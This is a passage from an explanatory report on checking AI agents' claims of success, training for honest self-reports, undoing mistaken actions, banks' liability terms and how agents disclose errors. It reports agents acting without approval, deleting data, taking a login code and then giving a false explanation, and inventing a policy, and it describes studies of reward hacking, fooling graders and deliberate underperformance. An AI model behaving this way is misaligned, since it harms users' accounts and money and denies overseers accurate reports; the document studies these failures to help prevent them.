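5. Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified findings support it. Here the totals differ, so the agent has not met the requirement.

Separating the verifier from the first model's reasoning reduces the chance that both make the same mistake. Sauron's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96. It fell by 0.03 without the model that judges interpretive findings and by 0.15 without the log.

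Sanayei and colleagues tested the checker Sauron on 100 simulated personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 requirements that people had judged. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron identified unmet requirements with 94% precision and 97% recall. In a second test, they planted faults in 637 runs and paired each with a clean version. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. It caught every planted fault in which an action silently failed to change anything. Two other checkers with access to the full log flagged the clean versions of those runs more often than the faulty ones.

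| Checker | What it looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron, from Sanayei and colleagues | Unmet requirements in personal-assistant tasks | 94% | 97% |
| FaithDetector, from Yang and colleagues | Unfaithful claims in coding reports | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Word-based detector, from Advani, flagging 10% of runs | False successes in customer service | 50% | 72% |
| Best model judge in Advani, flagging 10% of runs | False successes in customer service | 58% | 13% |

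These figures can't be used to rank the checkers, because each did a different task. Precision also depends on how common the faults are. About 30% of the requirements in Sauron's test were unmet, but only about 7% of the runs that Advani's detector sorted were false successes.

Sauron also had two advantages that a consumer product would lack. Each task came with about 26 requirements written by people, and the simulation let Sauron read the whole final state. A program checking a personal agent would have to derive the requirements from a request like "sort out my subscriptions", and could read only what each service shows the user. Checking the 100 tasks cost $298, or about $3 each, which may be reasonable for a large bank transfer but not for a calendar entry.

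### What a check does to 100 tasks

An imperfect check can still remove most false reports. In this invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds in 80. It reports "done" for all 80 successes and for 12 of the 20 failures, and admits the other 8, so 12 of its 92 "done" reports (13%) are false.

The maker now adds a check that catches 75% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. The program sends flagged reports to the user as unconfirmed:

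| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| True "done" reports | 80 | 76 |
| False "done" reports | 12 | 3 |
| Share of "done" reports that are false | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Reports sent to the user as unconfirmed | 0 | 13 |

Nine of the 13 unconfirmed reports are false and four are true. Investigating all 13 takes the user some time, but without the check the user would have to inspect all 92 reports to find the nine false ones.

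A second check with the same error rates would catch three-quarters of the remaining false reports if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, cutting the false share to about 1%. If it made the same mistakes, the share would stay at 3.8%. Real checkers fall in between. The scores of Advani's detector and the best judge had a correlation of 0.41, and combining them raised the AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.855. Checking the current state of the user's account would probably add more than having another model read the same log.

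The check becomes less useful to the user as the agent improves. If only 2 of the 92 "done" reports were false, the same check would flag 6 on average, of which 1.5 would actually be false. Users who find that three out of four warnings are mistaken may stop reading them. To prevent this, the program can reload the service's record before contacting the user, and send a warning only if the report is still in doubt.

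### Linking the records of several companies

Some disputes can't be settled from any one company's records. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the payment service has a record of a charge, and the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction.

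Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, proposes a task reference, a random identifier for a single job that travels with every request the agent makes:

1. The agent's provider turns the user's request into explicit limits, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the user approves them.
2. The provider signs a record that ties the limits to the user's account, the agent and the task reference.
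3. The shop checks the signed record before it accepts an order.
4. The shop, the payment service and the provider each store the reference with their own records, in a form that reveals later changes.

An investigator could then search for one reference and find the instruction, the order and the charge. The reference contains no name or account number, but it could still let companies link a person's activities. Luitel therefore wants it to expire quickly and to be visible only to the companies involved.

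Parts of this already exist. Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records of the limits that a user approved and of what each party saw. The protocol doesn't settle who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents acting for users to keep records of their actions, but it doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

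The proposal depends on shops agreeing to take part, and they may see little benefit in refusing orders they can currently accept. It could also preserve a mistake. If the provider turns "don't buy it yet" into "buy it later" and the user approves without reading, every company will record the same wrong instruction.

### Rewarding the report separately from the task

The checks described so far catch false reports after a model has written them. Developers can also try to train models to write fewer false reports by changing what graders reward. Smyth and colleagues point out that developers often give a whole run a single score. A grader who likes convincing summaries may then score an honest account of partial work below a false claim of complete work.

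Some invented numbers show how punishing an admission can teach concealment. An agent has failed a task. If it claims success and the grader believes it, it scores 1. If the grader catches the false claim, it scores −*c*. If it admits the failure, it scores −*p*. When the grader catches false claims with probability *d*, a false claim scores (1 − *d*) − *d* × *c* on average. Admitting the failure scores better only if

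*c* > (1 − *d* + *p*) / *d*

Suppose the grader catches 75% of false claims. If admitting a failure carries no penalty, honesty is the better choice whenever the penalty for a caught false claim is above 1/3. If admitting a failure carries a penalty of 0.5, the penalty for a caught false claim has to exceed 1. If the grader also catches only 25% of false claims, it has to exceed 5. A developer who penalises admitted failures to get more tasks done therefore needs either a much better grader or much harsher penalties for false claims.

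Rewarding every admission with a bonus creates a different problem, because an agent that booked the right hotel can earn the bonus by apologising for not comparing more hotels. The user then has to find the one important admission among many trivial ones. A large bonus can also encourage an agent to give up. Suppose a completed task scores 1, an admitted failure scores 0.9, and the agent has a 50% chance of completing a hard task. Trying and admitting any failure averages 0.95, only 0.05 more than giving up at once and admitting it, so a small penalty for extra steps could make giving up the better choice.

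The score should therefore depend on whether the report is accurate, whether the news is good or bad. Yang and colleagues suggest a test that keeps the work the same and varies only the report, which is overstated, faithful or too cautious. All three versions should get the same score for the task and different scores for the report. Including the cautious version matters because an agent can avoid making false claims by making no claims at all.

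*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains a model to reply honestly when a user asks whether its previous answer was true. GPT-4.1 generated 385 factual questions, and each appears twice in the training data, once followed by a correct answer and once by a false one, so a model that always admitted an error would be wrong in half of the examples.

Developers could use a checker such as FaithDetector to score reports during training, but models might learn to exploit its weaknesses. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to simulate software tools' responses. It began adding assurances of success, which raised the scores a judge gave it without making its predictions more accurate.

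### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI has tested a way to separate the two rewards completely, described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). After answering, the model follows a developer instruction to write a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, analyzes whether the answer met each one, and states any uncertainties. For Nadia's request, an honest confession would list "compare four hotels" as a goal and mark it as not met.

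One grader scores the answer in the usual way. A second grader scores only the honesty of the confession, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. In the terms of the example above, admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the model's reward (*p* = 0), because the model keeps whatever it received for the answer, even if it cheated. It also receives a reward for describing the cheating accurately. The second grader doesn't need to be given the truth in advance, so developers can use the method on ordinary training tasks.

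In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect models to confess honestly even to a grader that they could fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating gets more reward on average. When the model writes its confession, it could try to trick the grader again, with the same 50% chance of success. But it could instead point to the exact lines where it cheated, which are easy to verify. If the grader accepts this honest confession more than half the time, honesty gets more reward on average.

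An experiment with a weak grader supported this argument. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to label sentences with false word counts, such as "(12)", and the grader became less accurate at judging the answers. The grader for the model's confessions was equally weak, but the confessions became more accurate until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

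OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so the model must have failed to confess a higher share of its violations. If it had broken instructions in 44% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess one violation in ten.

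In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to state that it had failed a goal because of that behaviour. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, and most of those confessions correctly reported no bad behaviour. The training therefore does not seem to have produced many false admissions.

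Results got worse on one test, which gave the model a reason to answer badly on purpose, because a high score would supposedly stop its developers from releasing it. After training, the model often admitted that it had given wrong answers, but not why. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline.

The researchers also compared confessions with having a second model check the first model's written reasoning for misbehaviour. In many of the tests, the second model did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some the confession helped. Several of the tests measured whether a hint had influenced an answer, which a confession about broken instructions may not cover. Because a confession has a fixed structure, the model may also leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

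All these results come from OpenAI, which describes the original work as a small-scale proof of concept. The argument for honesty also assumes that a false confession is hard to defend. A more capable model might learn which false confessions its grader accepts, and then admitting the truth would no longer be easier than lying.

A model also can't confess to a failure it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that most missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. An agent that clicks "Cancel plan" and sees a normal page may honestly report no failure while the subscription continues. The failure would be found only by checking the account again.

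## Limiting and undoing a mistaken action

A check of the account may show that the agent cancelled the wrong plan or wrote to the wrong person. How much anyone can repair depends on what the agent did and how soon someone notices.

### What can still be undone

| Class | Example | Possible repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully reversible | A draft saved in the user's own mailbox | Delete it | Nothing, if nobody else could open it |
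| Reversible at a cost | A hotel room with a £30 cancellation fee | Cancel it | The fee |
| Correctable but already seen | An email to the wrong colleague | Send a correction | The colleague has read the first email |
| Irreversible | A home address given to a stranger, or a non-refundable ticket | Limit further harm | The stranger knows the address, or the money is gone |

According to the AI Incident Database, Instinct reportedly sent an email from the Moxxie Ventures founder's account without approval in August 2026. A correction could explain such an email, but the recipient would already have it.

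Researchers have tried to define these classes formally. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) evaluates a specification and registry of reversibility classes for agents' actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the outside world. A program can always roll back the agent's knowledge by cutting recent text from the model's input, but it can roll back only some of the outside changes. The paper calls an action *a* reversible if some other action *a*⁻¹ cancels it exactly:

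exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

Here "id" means that nothing has changed after both actions. Cancelling the hotel room fails this test because the user is £30 poorer.

*Revisable by Design* treats reversibility as a property of the task's tools, known before the agent starts. For consumer services, reversibility also depends on timing. A room may be free to cancel until Thursday evening and cost the full price after that, so the program should save the deadline with the booking. One step can also have several effects, and only some of them may be reversible. When Muse arranged Matt Robb's keyboard sale, it accepted an offer and shared his address. He could still have backed out of the sale, but he could not undo the disclosure.

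### A refund is a new action

When an action can't be exactly reversed, the agent may be able to offset its effect with a compensating action. If it pays £84 for the wrong ferry on Monday and gets a refund on Friday, the bank statement shows two transactions, and the user has been without the money for four days. Emailing a correction can even spread the mistake, because someone who overlooked the original may now go back and read it.

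Database designers developed the Saga pattern in the 1980s to handle long chains of actions. Each step has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the program runs the compensating actions in reverse order. For example, if an agent books a flight and a hotel but then can't get a rental car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

*POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, describes two systems that apply this idea to language models. In SagaLLM, a model writes the compensating actions while planning the work. STRATUS has a separate "Undo Agent" that keeps a stack of completed actions and reverses them if a severity score indicates that the attempted fix made the problem worse.

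A compensating action, such as a cancellation or refund, can fail like any other action. If each cancellation works 95% of the time and failures are independent, there is about a 90% chance that the hotel and flight cancellations both work. The agent therefore has to check the account, amount and result of a refund as carefully as it should have checked the original payment.

### What researchers have tested

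Rollback is easier on a computer the researchers control. A program can save a copy of the agent's record and files, called a checkpoint, and return to it after a mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the record and files together and gives the agent information from its earlier attempts, so it doesn't have to rediscover what went wrong.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent itself request a return to an earlier state by calling a rollback tool. The agent has to give a reason, such as repeated actions without progress or an assumption it now believes is wrong. The tool can't change the environment directly. After the rollback, the agent continues from the earlier state with a lesson about the failed attempt. The researchers compared this agent with others whose prompts never mentioned rollback, so the results reflect the combined effect of the tool and the extra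 instructions.

Restoring a checkpoint can cause an agent to repeat an action it has already taken on an outside service. Suppose it pays a dentist's deposit, has trouble with the appointment form and returns to a checkpoint from before the payment. The restored record doesn't include the payment, so the agent pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several recent studies found agents repeating actions in this way when the program kept no separate record of the outside actions already taken.

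Planarian, one system covered there, combines the two methods by taking a snapshot of local files and recording a compensating action for each remote change. This works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed. AgentRewind needs an environment that the program can copy, but a user's agent can't copy and restore a bank's servers.

Rollback is also rare in the research literature. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27. Some of these only restore a stored fact or recover a half-finished workflow, and mechanisms for undoing a completed payment or deletion are rarer still. According to the survey, rollback depends on a record, made at the time of the action, that links the action to its consequences.

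### Repairing a post from the wrong account

Bob's tweet from Erik's account shows what a repair involves after an identity mix-up. Bob's published timeline covers the login and the code, but not what happened to the tweet. A full repair would have seven steps:

1. **Stop further actions.** Bob stopped the whole posting loop. Stopping only the current run would have left the next one to start within 30 minutes.
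2. **Keep the log.** The program copies it somewhere the agent can't edit. Bob commented out the wrong tokens instead of deleting them, which kept the user ID that identified their owner.
3. **Find everything done under that identity.** Two days of half-hour cycles gave the program roughly 96 chances to post as Erik. To find out how many tweets it sent, someone has to compare the agent's log with Erik's account, which also contains his own posts.
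4. **Tell the user.** Erik had already noticed the tweet, but he also needed to know that his tokens were in Bob's settings and how long the program had used them.
5. **Propose repairs.** Erik could delete the reply, leave it up with an explanation, or delete it and have Bob post it again from the right account. Deleting it might confuse people who had already answered.
6. **Carry out the approved repairs.** Bob no longer had access to Erik's account, and restoring the access would have brought back the original risk. Erik would have had to delete the tweet himself.
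7. **Confirm the result.** Someone opens the conversation in a browser that is not logged in, then checks that the next posting cycle runs under Bob's name.

The program has to be able to stop the agent without relying on the model, because an agent that ignores other instructions may also ignore one to stop. OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm with her before acting, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

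### When the agent can repair first

Waiting for the user's approval sometimes makes the damage worse. If an agent shares a folder of medical letters with the wrong group, more people may open it every minute. The agent can reasonably remove their access at once and tell the user immediately afterwards, provided that:

- delay would add to the harm
- the user can easily reverse the repair
- the repair is within the permissions the user has given
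- the program has saved the evidence first

For the folder, that evidence includes who had access, when they got it and, if the service shows it, who opened which letter. The agent can always stop its own activity without asking, but it should check with the user before arranging a refund or apologizing to the people who saw the letters.

If the agent cleans up without telling anyone, it can destroy evidence the user needs. Shane Mac learned from an employee's screenshot that his agent had posted his bank balances in Slack. If the agent had deleted the message before anyone warned him, Mac would not have known which figures his staff had seen. He would also have had no reason to separate the agent's access to his bank from its access to Slack.

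An agent that fixes a mistake without telling the user can also cause a second one. Suppose it books the same hotel twice and then cancels one of the bookings. The user, who has noticed the duplicate but doesn't know about the cancellation, cancels the other booking and is left without a room.

### What revoking access leaves behind

After a mistake, users may want to cut off the agent completely. Revoking a connector's access stops the connector from fetching new data with that credential. Revocation doesn't delete copies that the agent's maker already holds, end sessions in the agent's browser, or reverse earlier actions. The agent may also still reach the account another way, as Google warns Gemini Agent may do with Gmail through its browser.

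Reports differ on whether Instinct kept accessing users' mail after they disconnected it. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, states that the agent "continued accessing inboxes after access was revoked". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026) gives a more specific account, which attributes Claire Vo's case to retained copies and states that continued access is unconfirmed.

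A user can block continued access through Google's settings, but only Instinct can delete the copies it has kept. To find out which problem they have, a user can send themselves a new email after disconnecting and ask the agent about it. If the agent can describe the new email, it still has some way to access new mail. If it can describe only older messages, stored copies are the more likely explanation.

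The Geek's *Персональный ИИ-агент Instinct вызвал вопросы к приватности пользователей* reports that one tester at first found no way to delete the Gmail records Instinct had stored, though Instinct later added one. Captain Compliance reports that testers also objected to terms giving the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store and reproduce users' material. Disconnecting an account doesn't cancel such a licence.

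A thorough user therefore disconnects the agent in its own settings and in the service's, signs out of all sessions, changes any password the agent had, cancels its scheduled tasks and asks the maker to delete stored data. The user also saves dated confirmation of each step, because at least one bank may ask for proof.

### Who bears the loss

When an agent's error can't be repaired, someone has to cover the loss. The research centre FinRegLab interviewed people in and around the financial industry for *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), and they considered responsibility for agents' errors among the most urgent issues. In late 2026, several large US banks wrote terms that put much of the risk on customers.

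In November, Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using third-party AI agents. If a customer gives an agent access anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by the customer. The same applies if the login details leak and another person or agent uses them. Citi accepts no duty to investigate, even when the agent's action conflicts with the customer's instructions. Customers are responsible for misread instructions, unintended actions and actions beyond the authority they gave, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The section does not cover Citi's own AI tools.

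Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), tells customers that the bank may treat an agent's requests as if the customer had made them directly, and that customers are responsible for managing the agent's access. According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish article that draws on American Banker and Wired, customers must revoke an agent's authority in time, keep proof and show it if the bank asks. They remain liable until they have told the bank. A spokesperson explained that customers can revoke an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see that they have done so.

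Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made a customer responsible for transactions by anyone they let use an account, including ones the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this. But that person had a separate username, and the bank could end their access when the customer asked. An agent that logs in with the customer's own password has no separate access for the bank to remove.

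The banks' policies differ, as summaries in National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) and EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* show:

| Bank | Access for outside agents | Position on losses |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | No logins or transactions; limited read-only access through some approved providers | Customer responsible, subject to applicable law |
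| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's own risk; the bank may block it | Customer responsible for the agent's transactions |
| JPMorgan Chase | No logins with customers' credentials; read-only access through approved providers | From January 2027, giving an agent access authorises everything it does |
| Bank of America | Limited while the bank works out rules on liability | Warns that customers may be responsible |

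Banks' restrictions on agents don't show that agents have caused large losses. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports behind the restrictions do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers. Banks have trouble telling a customer from an agent using the customer's password, and some agents have phoned banks without explicit instruction, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account paying 3% interest, and The Paypers cites an estimate that paying that rate on deposits that now earn nothing would cost three large banks $47 billion a year.

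The contracts may not be decisive. According to The Paypers, US officials believe the law may need clarifying on how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. One unresolved case is an agent that keeps acting after its user has revoked its access. Realtid, citing American Banker, quotes Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asking who would be responsible if the customer could prove they had told the agent to stop.

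## What agents should say about their own mistakes, and what disclosure achieves

According to Business Insider, Instinct took a login code from user Mehdi Jamei's email without his permission. It told him it had used a saved session, and admitted taking the code only when he pressed it. Taking the code and giving a false explanation were separate failures, though this is only one user's account.

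Instinct could read Jamei's mail, including any login codes sent there. He might have agreed if the agent had asked. He can prevent a repeat by cutting off its access to his mail or having codes sent somewhere it can't read.

A user who believes the false explanation that the agent used a saved session will clear the browser's cookies. This won't keep the agent out, because it can fetch the next login code and log in again.

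An agent can lose a user's trust by taking one unauthorised step. Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of Moxxie Ventures, disconnected her email from Instinct after it sent an innocuous message without checking with her, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*. A false explanation probably damages trust more, because it casts doubt on everything else the agent has reported. Even if Jamei blocks access to his codes, he can't recheck every earlier message.

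*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) cites research that separates failures of competence, such as errors, from failures of integrity, such as dishonesty. Taking the code could look like clumsy eagerness to finish the job. The claim about a saved session looks dishonest, though nobody can show that the model intended to deceive him.

A false explanation can do damage even when the original fault is minor. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 documented incidents from two public databases. In one incident, Cursor's support agent, replying to customers as "Sam", blamed a login bug on a single-device policy that did not exist. Customers complained publicly, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions.

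### Why an agent's explanation may be a reconstruction

An agent asked how it logged in, or where a stray bank balance came from, can answer only from its record. If the record includes the step in which the agent opened the email with the login code, the model can report it. If the program has shortened the record to "logged in successfully", the model has to guess, and it might say it used a saved session because that is a plausible way to log in. Business Insider's story doesn't establish which happened in Jamei's case.

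An admission made under pressure can also be a reconstruction. A user who asks "You took the code from my email, didn't you?" has supplied the answer, and a model that tends to agree may repeat it. The inbox and the tool log are better evidence, because the inbox would contain a message with a code from the minute of the login, and the log would record whether the agent opened it.

Models can also be wrong about what they can access. In another incident collected by Wang and colleagues, Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's.

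Explanations that mention feelings are the hardest to check. After Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database in July 2025, it wrote, "I panicked instead of thinking." Engineers can look in a log for the command that deleted the database, but they can't use the log to check whether the agent panicked. People often write such sentences after an accident, so a model trained on their writing can produce one whatever the cause was. The sentence also doesn't identify anything an engineer could fix.

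A disclosure should therefore separate three kinds of statement:

| Kind | What it rests on | Example for an unexpected login |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | An entry in the program's log or the service's own history | "I opened an email containing a login code at 09:14." |
| Inferred | The model's best guess from those records | "I probably used that code, because the login followed 20 seconds later." |
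| Unknown | Nothing that anyone has checked | "I don't know whether I have used other codes from your inbox." |

The program can enforce part of this by requiring every statement marked as recorded to link to a log entry. Any explanation of why the model chose an action should count as inferred, since the log contains only what the model did and wrote.

### Two apologies from 2025

In late 2025, a Reddit user was building an app with Antigravity, Google's coding tool, when its agent offered to clear a cache and wiped an entire drive. Landymore quotes their exchange in *Google’s AI Deletes User’s Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology*. The user asked whether he had given permission to delete everything. The agent replied that he had not, and that its command "appears to have incorrectly targeted the root of your D: drive". When he told it he had lost everything, it wrote, "I am absolutely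 devastated to hear this. I cannot express how sorry I am."

The sentence about the command is useful because it names the drive and gives a likely cause, based on the log. The expressions of devastation give the user nothing to act on. In the passages Landymore quotes, the agent doesn't tell the user whether the files are recoverable or what to do next. Both questions were urgent because the command had bypassed the recycle bin. According to Wang and colleagues, attempts to recover the files largely failed.

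The Replit agent began its confession by saying clearly what it had done: "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze." It was less reliable about the damage. It wrote, "I destroyed months of your work in seconds," but Landymore reports that the owner eventually recovered the data. Agents should avoid overstating the damage, because a user who believes the data is gone may not try to recover it.

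A useful disclosure covers six points:

- what happened
- in which account, or on which device
- who or what it affects
- what is still at risk
- what the agent has already repaired
- what the user has to decide

Here is the Antigravity message rewritten along these lines, with the time and some details invented:

> I deleted the files on your D: drive at 14:32, and they are not in the recycle bin. I recommend that you stop using that drive now, because saving anything to it could overwrite files that are still recoverable. The log shows that my command to clear the project's cache targeted the whole drive. You had not given me permission to do that. I probably wrote the folder's address incorrectly, but I have not confirmed this. The log shows no deletions on your other drives. I don't know how many files you can recover or whether you have a backup. I have stopped all work and have not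 restored anything. You can restore a backup, run recovery software from another drive, or take the disk to a specialist. I'm sorry.

The warning comes early because any further use could make the loss worse. The apology is two words long. The program can fill in the time and the command from the log, as in the stop report after an uncertain payment.

An agent's admission of a mistake should be brief but still tell the user what they need to know. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* describes how Shane Mac's agent admitted in two short sentences that it had posted his bank balances to the wrong audience. Mac also needed to know which colleagues could see the message and whether it was still there.

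### Telling the user before they ask

The Antigravity and Replit agents apologised for losses their users were almost certain to notice. Other mistakes stay hidden until someone else reveals them. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, recorded a Portland couple's private conversation and sent the recording to an employee of the husband. The couple found out only when the employee told them. Mac learned of his agent's post from a member of his staff, and Matt Robb learned that Muse had shared his address only after a buyer turned up outside his house, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

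Prompt disclosure gives the user a chance to limit the harm. If Muse had told Robb as soon as it gave out his address, he could have written to the buyer, changed the meeting place or at least arranged to be at home.

Users also need to know about mistakes to judge how far to rely on an agent. Stanton's email did no obvious damage, but she learned from it that Instinct might send messages without approval, and she withdrew its access. If she had never found out, she would have kept trusting it with her inbox, wrongly believing that it would send nothing without approval.

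The survey by Mittal and colleagues suggests that users may be missing some mistakes. Participants were more likely to report the kinds of failure that raters considered easy to notice (rho = 0.46 across the 23 categories). Hard-to-notice failures may be rarer, but some participants may have had them without knowing.

Finally, disclosure lets someone correct the cause. After Stanton's complaint, the company behind Instinct said it had made changes to prevent some actions. A fault that nobody reports can spread. In one incident collected by Wang and colleagues, the coding agent Lovable wrote a login check that "allows the people it should block", and the error reached more than 170 apps before anyone noticed.

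Lovable's agent probably could not have disclosed this error, because nothing in the incident suggests that it had detected it. The duty to disclose therefore depends on checks that find mistakes. It also covers past actions. If an agent discovers that a connector has been opening the wrong account, it should list everything it did through that connector since the last confirmed check, including tasks it reported as successful.

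### How serious a mistake has to be

Users will learn to ignore an agent that reports every misclick. During a typical booking, the agent might open the wrong menu, mistype a date and have to load a page twice, none of which matters once it has corrected the problem. Users already stop reading approval prompts when there are too many, and they would probably do the same with error reports.

An agent should interrupt the user about a mistake if telling them now, rather than at the end of the task, could prevent a loss that outweighs the disruption. Suppose the agent books the same £120 hotel room twice, free cancellation ends at 18:00, and it doesn't have permission to cancel. At 17:00 the user can still save £120, so the interruption is worthwhile. If free cancellation lasts another week, the agent can include the mistake in its final report instead.

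| Consequence | When to tell the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is growing, or a chance to prevent it will soon pass | At once | A stranger has received the user's address |
| Money moved, another person saw something, or the agent exceeded its permission, but nothing is urgent | At the top of the next report, even after a repair | The agent took a login code from the inbox |
| The result may be less reliable than it looks | Beside the result | The agent skipped two of four hotels |
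| The agent undid the mistake and nobody else saw it | In the log, for users who want to look | The agent chose the wrong date and changed it before searching |

Exceeding a permission belongs in the table even when it causes no damage, because the user set the limit and needs to know whether it works. False statements to the user belong there too, and an agent that discovers it has made one should correct it before the user is likely to act on it.

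Small mistakes can also matter when they recur. One failed click on an airline's website is trivial, but if the agent has entered the wrong date on six of its last ten visits, mentioning that in the report could keep the user from buying a ticket for the wrong date.

The program should set the minimum that must be reported, as it does for approvals, and the model can report more. A model that decides alone what to report may rate its own mistakes as minor, especially if its training rewarded reports that sound successful. This scheme is a proposal, and the experiments on apologies described below did not test when an agent should interrupt the user.

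### Admitting errors that never happened

Agents can also apologise for things they didn't do, which can be as harmful as denying a real mistake. Mittal and colleagues group excessive apology with excessive flattery in one category, and 13 of the 16 participants who rated it had experienced it. None had mentioned it when asked beforehand to recall a failure.

Suppose a user sees an unfamiliar login to her email and asks the agent whether it was responsible. The agent replies, "Yes, I'm sorry, that was me," because apologising is a common response to an accusation. She stops worrying, and the intruder who logged in keeps reading her mail. Less seriously, a user might cancel a valid booking because the agent agreed it was a mistake.

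The agent should therefore check its log before it admits anything. If it finds no matching entry, it can tell the user that it has no record of the login and that its log covers the whole period. It can also suggest that she treat the login as someone else's until she knows more. If part of the log is missing, it has to say so. OpenAI's tests of confession training found few false admissions, but they examined a model's separate report on its own answer, not a conversation with a worried user.

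### What experiments show about trust

Makers may worry that an agent that volunteers its mistakes will lose users to one that doesn't. Sen and Lee's experiment comes closest to testing unprompted disclosure. They recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew itself, a web page or an expert chatbot named Dr. Kerry.

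All three corrections changed participants' beliefs about equally well, but people who heard the correction from Drew trusted it more:

| Who corrected the error | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

One participant thought that checking and correcting its own statements made Drew "appear more honest". Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserved Drew's credibility, but the comparison supports only the narrower claim that trust was higher after self-correction than after an outside correction. Participants rated Drew only at the end, so trust may still have fallen. No group was left with the false belief uncorrected, so the experiment also can't show whether admitting an error is better than staying silent. The mistake was also about spinach, which does the user no harm,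 unlike a mistake that loses a deposit.

People generally prefer a chatbot's apology to explain what went wrong. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people saw conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, apologised and corrected it. They chose between a bare apology, one that explained the error and one that expressed empathy. Most often they favoured the explanation, but they preferred empathy after a biased career suggestion and had no clear preference after an invented citation. Every conversation included an apology and a successful correction, so the study tested how to word an apology but not whether to disclose a mistake.

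The same participants were more willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after it gave a wrong reservation time than after it invented a citation. This fits the view that making something up reduces trust more than a factual error does. It is only indirect evidence about Jamei, because inventing a citation is different from misreporting the agent's own actions.

Studies of robots give a less comfortable result, because denial sometimes works. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, had people repeatedly choose whether to let a robot deliver medicine or steer it themselves. The robot failed in a quarter of its autonomous deliveries and then gave one of four kinds of message. From the choices of 16 participants, the researchers estimated how each message changed trust:

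| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

With so few participants, small differences between these figures mean little. The game's scoring also shows why a maker shouldn't aim for the highest trust. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot earned 30. At a 75% success rate, an autonomous delivery earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, so participants would have scored more by steering every time. A message that kept their trust high therefore encouraged the worse choice. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault.

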